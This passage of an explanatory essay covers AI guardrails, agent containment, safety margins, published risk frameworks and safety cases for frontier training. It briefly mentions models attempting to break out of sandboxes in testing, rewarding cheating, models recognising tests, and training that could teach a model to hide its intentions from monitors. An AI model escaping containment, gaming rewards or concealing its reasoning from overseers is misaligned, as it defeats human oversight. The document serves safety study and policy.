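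Restrictions on a hosted model also lose value when attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, considers guardrails on hosted models modestly effective but thinks nobody can practically prevent misuse by sophisticated users, who can turn to open models. He recommends that governments focus on the consequences of that misuse. If an unrestricted release would add $20 million a year in expected harm and a comparable open model will appear in six months, restricting access prevents at most about $10 million in total, rather than $20 million every year. That may still be worthwhile, particularly if defenders use the six months to fix flaws.

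### Limits that do not depend on the model's good behaviour

A filter or a well-trained model makes harm less likely, but a designer can make an action impossible only by removing the means of doing it. According to Rescorla, the best current practice for AI agents is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. This practice applies even when nobody is attacking, because an agent's behaviour is hard to predict.

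One of his examples is an agent that books meetings. It has one tool that checks when people are free and another that sends invitations. However badly it behaves, it cannot delete files, because it has no tool for that. It could still send a stranger an invitation containing confidential information. The designer can prevent this by letting the tool send invitations only to colleagues, and the limit will hold even if an attacker completely controls what the model writes.

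Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "guard" for a component that enforces such a limit. Engineers use guards when they cannot fully verify the main system. In a nuclear plant, for example, a protection system keeps pressure, temperature and other quantities within a safe range without needing a detailed picture of the reactor core. The guard can be much simpler than the system it protects, so engineers can check it more thoroughly. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise AI companies for trying to reduce risk mainly by adjusting the model itself, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

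OpenAI has moved towards limits of this kind since the Hugging Face attack. It now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access, because nobody can yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Its agents run in sandboxes that restrict what they can do, on virtual machines that separate them from the underlying computer, and in a computing cluster that is cut off from the internet. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out of these environments.

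These attempts are worst-case tests, but a later model may find a route that the testing models missed. OpenAI therefore also keeps monitoring in place and has to repeat the tests as its models improve.

Containment can delay work and make agents less useful. OpenAI requires its strictest security for all work with Astra, and in August many training and evaluation jobs were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. Designers therefore can't use containment to rule out every harm. It makes most sense for harms that would do great damage if missed and are hard to detect in time, and for powers that an agent does not need. The booking agent can do its job without access to payroll, but cutting a research agent off from the internet may make it much less useful.

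Bloomfield and Rushby point out that containment also depends on designers having anticipated the hazard. They say no modern aircraft accident has resulted from failing to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The failures have been in the requirements themselves, because engineers misjudged the hazards or the conditions in which the aircraft would fly.

### Safety margins and remaining risk

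Some risk remains even with guardrails, and somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability. For a model with "Critical" capability, it requires them during development too.

Whether safeguards reduce risk "sufficiently" depends on the company's goal. Suppose a model would cause 10 units of expected harm a year. A first set of safeguards costs 4 units and reduces the harm to 5, and a second set costs another 4 and reduces it to 3. A company that wanted the lowest possible risk would buy both, but one that wanted the lowest total cost of safeguards and harm would buy only the first, because the second costs 4 and prevents only 2 units of harm. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company should publish the maximum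 risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Otherwise its choice of safeguards sets an unstated limit, and outsiders can't tell if the company later relaxes it.

They recommend pairing each danger threshold with a level of protection that the safeguards must meet by the time a model reaches the threshold. A company that can't meet this requirement should pause. They also call for a safety margin, as does the European Union's code of practice, because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that sign must send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

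The right size for a margin depends on how wrong the estimates tend to be. Suppose the acceptable limit is 10 units of expected harm a year, and the true figure is more than three times the company's estimate one time in 20. To keep the chance of exceeding the limit below 5%, the company should act when its estimate reaches about 3.3. If its assessors have already tripled the estimate out of caution, the company should not apply the margin as well.

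A margin also has to cover growth in capability between tests. If a capability score doubles every six months and the company tests every three, the score can rise by about 41% before the next test, so the company should act when the score reaches 71% of the danger level. A company that tested every month could wait until it reached about 89%.

A guardrail's margin also has to allow for what its measure leaves out. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports on a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. OpenAI wants to define the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements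 from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous while its score stayed the same.

Requiring companies to publish their limits may also encourage them to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. A company that makes few or vague promises is less likely to violate its framework. All 12 frameworks they assessed scored low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain the low scores.

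### Safety cases before training continues

A developer can use a safety case to bring all these judgements together. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for applying them to advanced AI. The simplest argument is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. Developers can also argue that their controls would prevent harm even if the model were capable of it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

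Each argument needs different evidence. A developer who argues that a model is unable to cause harm has to test the most that anyone could get it to do. If the argument is that safeguards would prevent harm, people or models have to try hard to defeat them. If the argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt harm, the developer can estimate its average propensity to do so in ordinary use, but also needs to know how it behaves in unusual conditions.

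OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines that came with the proposal. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, and should set a limit on how often a model can recognise that it is being tested before the run is blocked. They should log agents' actions in storage that the agents can't alter, and have a monitoring system that automatically pauses a run before it does harm. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that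 training does not teach the model to hide its intentions from the monitors.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did not know whether the guidelines would be enough, but he thought they would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

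*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises how AI researchers had used safety cases. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case at the start of a project and use it to shape the design. AI safety cases have mostly come at the end and argued that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because of the decisions engineers made while building it, and tests such as firing birds at its engines are only one part of the argument. OpenAI's proposal partly answers this criticism because it applies while developers can still change the model. But its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also objects to separate cases for separate stages, since a decision at one stage can create a hazard at another.

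Another danger is what safety engineers call paper safety, where the safety case becomes a formality that approves a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead, because writing safety cases harms people's reasoning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. Both can be right, because the effect on reasoning depends on whether the writers are willing to conclude that the model is unsafe.

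Suppose 20% of models are dangerous, and a company can write a convincing case that a model is safe for 90% of the safe models and 60% of the dangerous ones. A convincing case then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to about 14%. If stricter reviewers still accepted the case for 90% of the safe models but for only 10% of the dangerous ones, an accepted case would lower the chance to less than 3%.

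Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers also consider a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases, which their inventors had meant to replace safety cases. That history is only a weak argument against using the two together. A developer's staff usually want the project to go ahead, and someone whose job is to argue that the system is dangerous has a reason to look for hazards the staff missed.

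The reviewers also need enough independence to reject a case. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 frameworks earned no credit for internal audit, and most did not describe a senior executive responsible for risk. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Altman and Brockman have since proposed requiring every company to show adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed capability limit. InfoCom reports that their proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.
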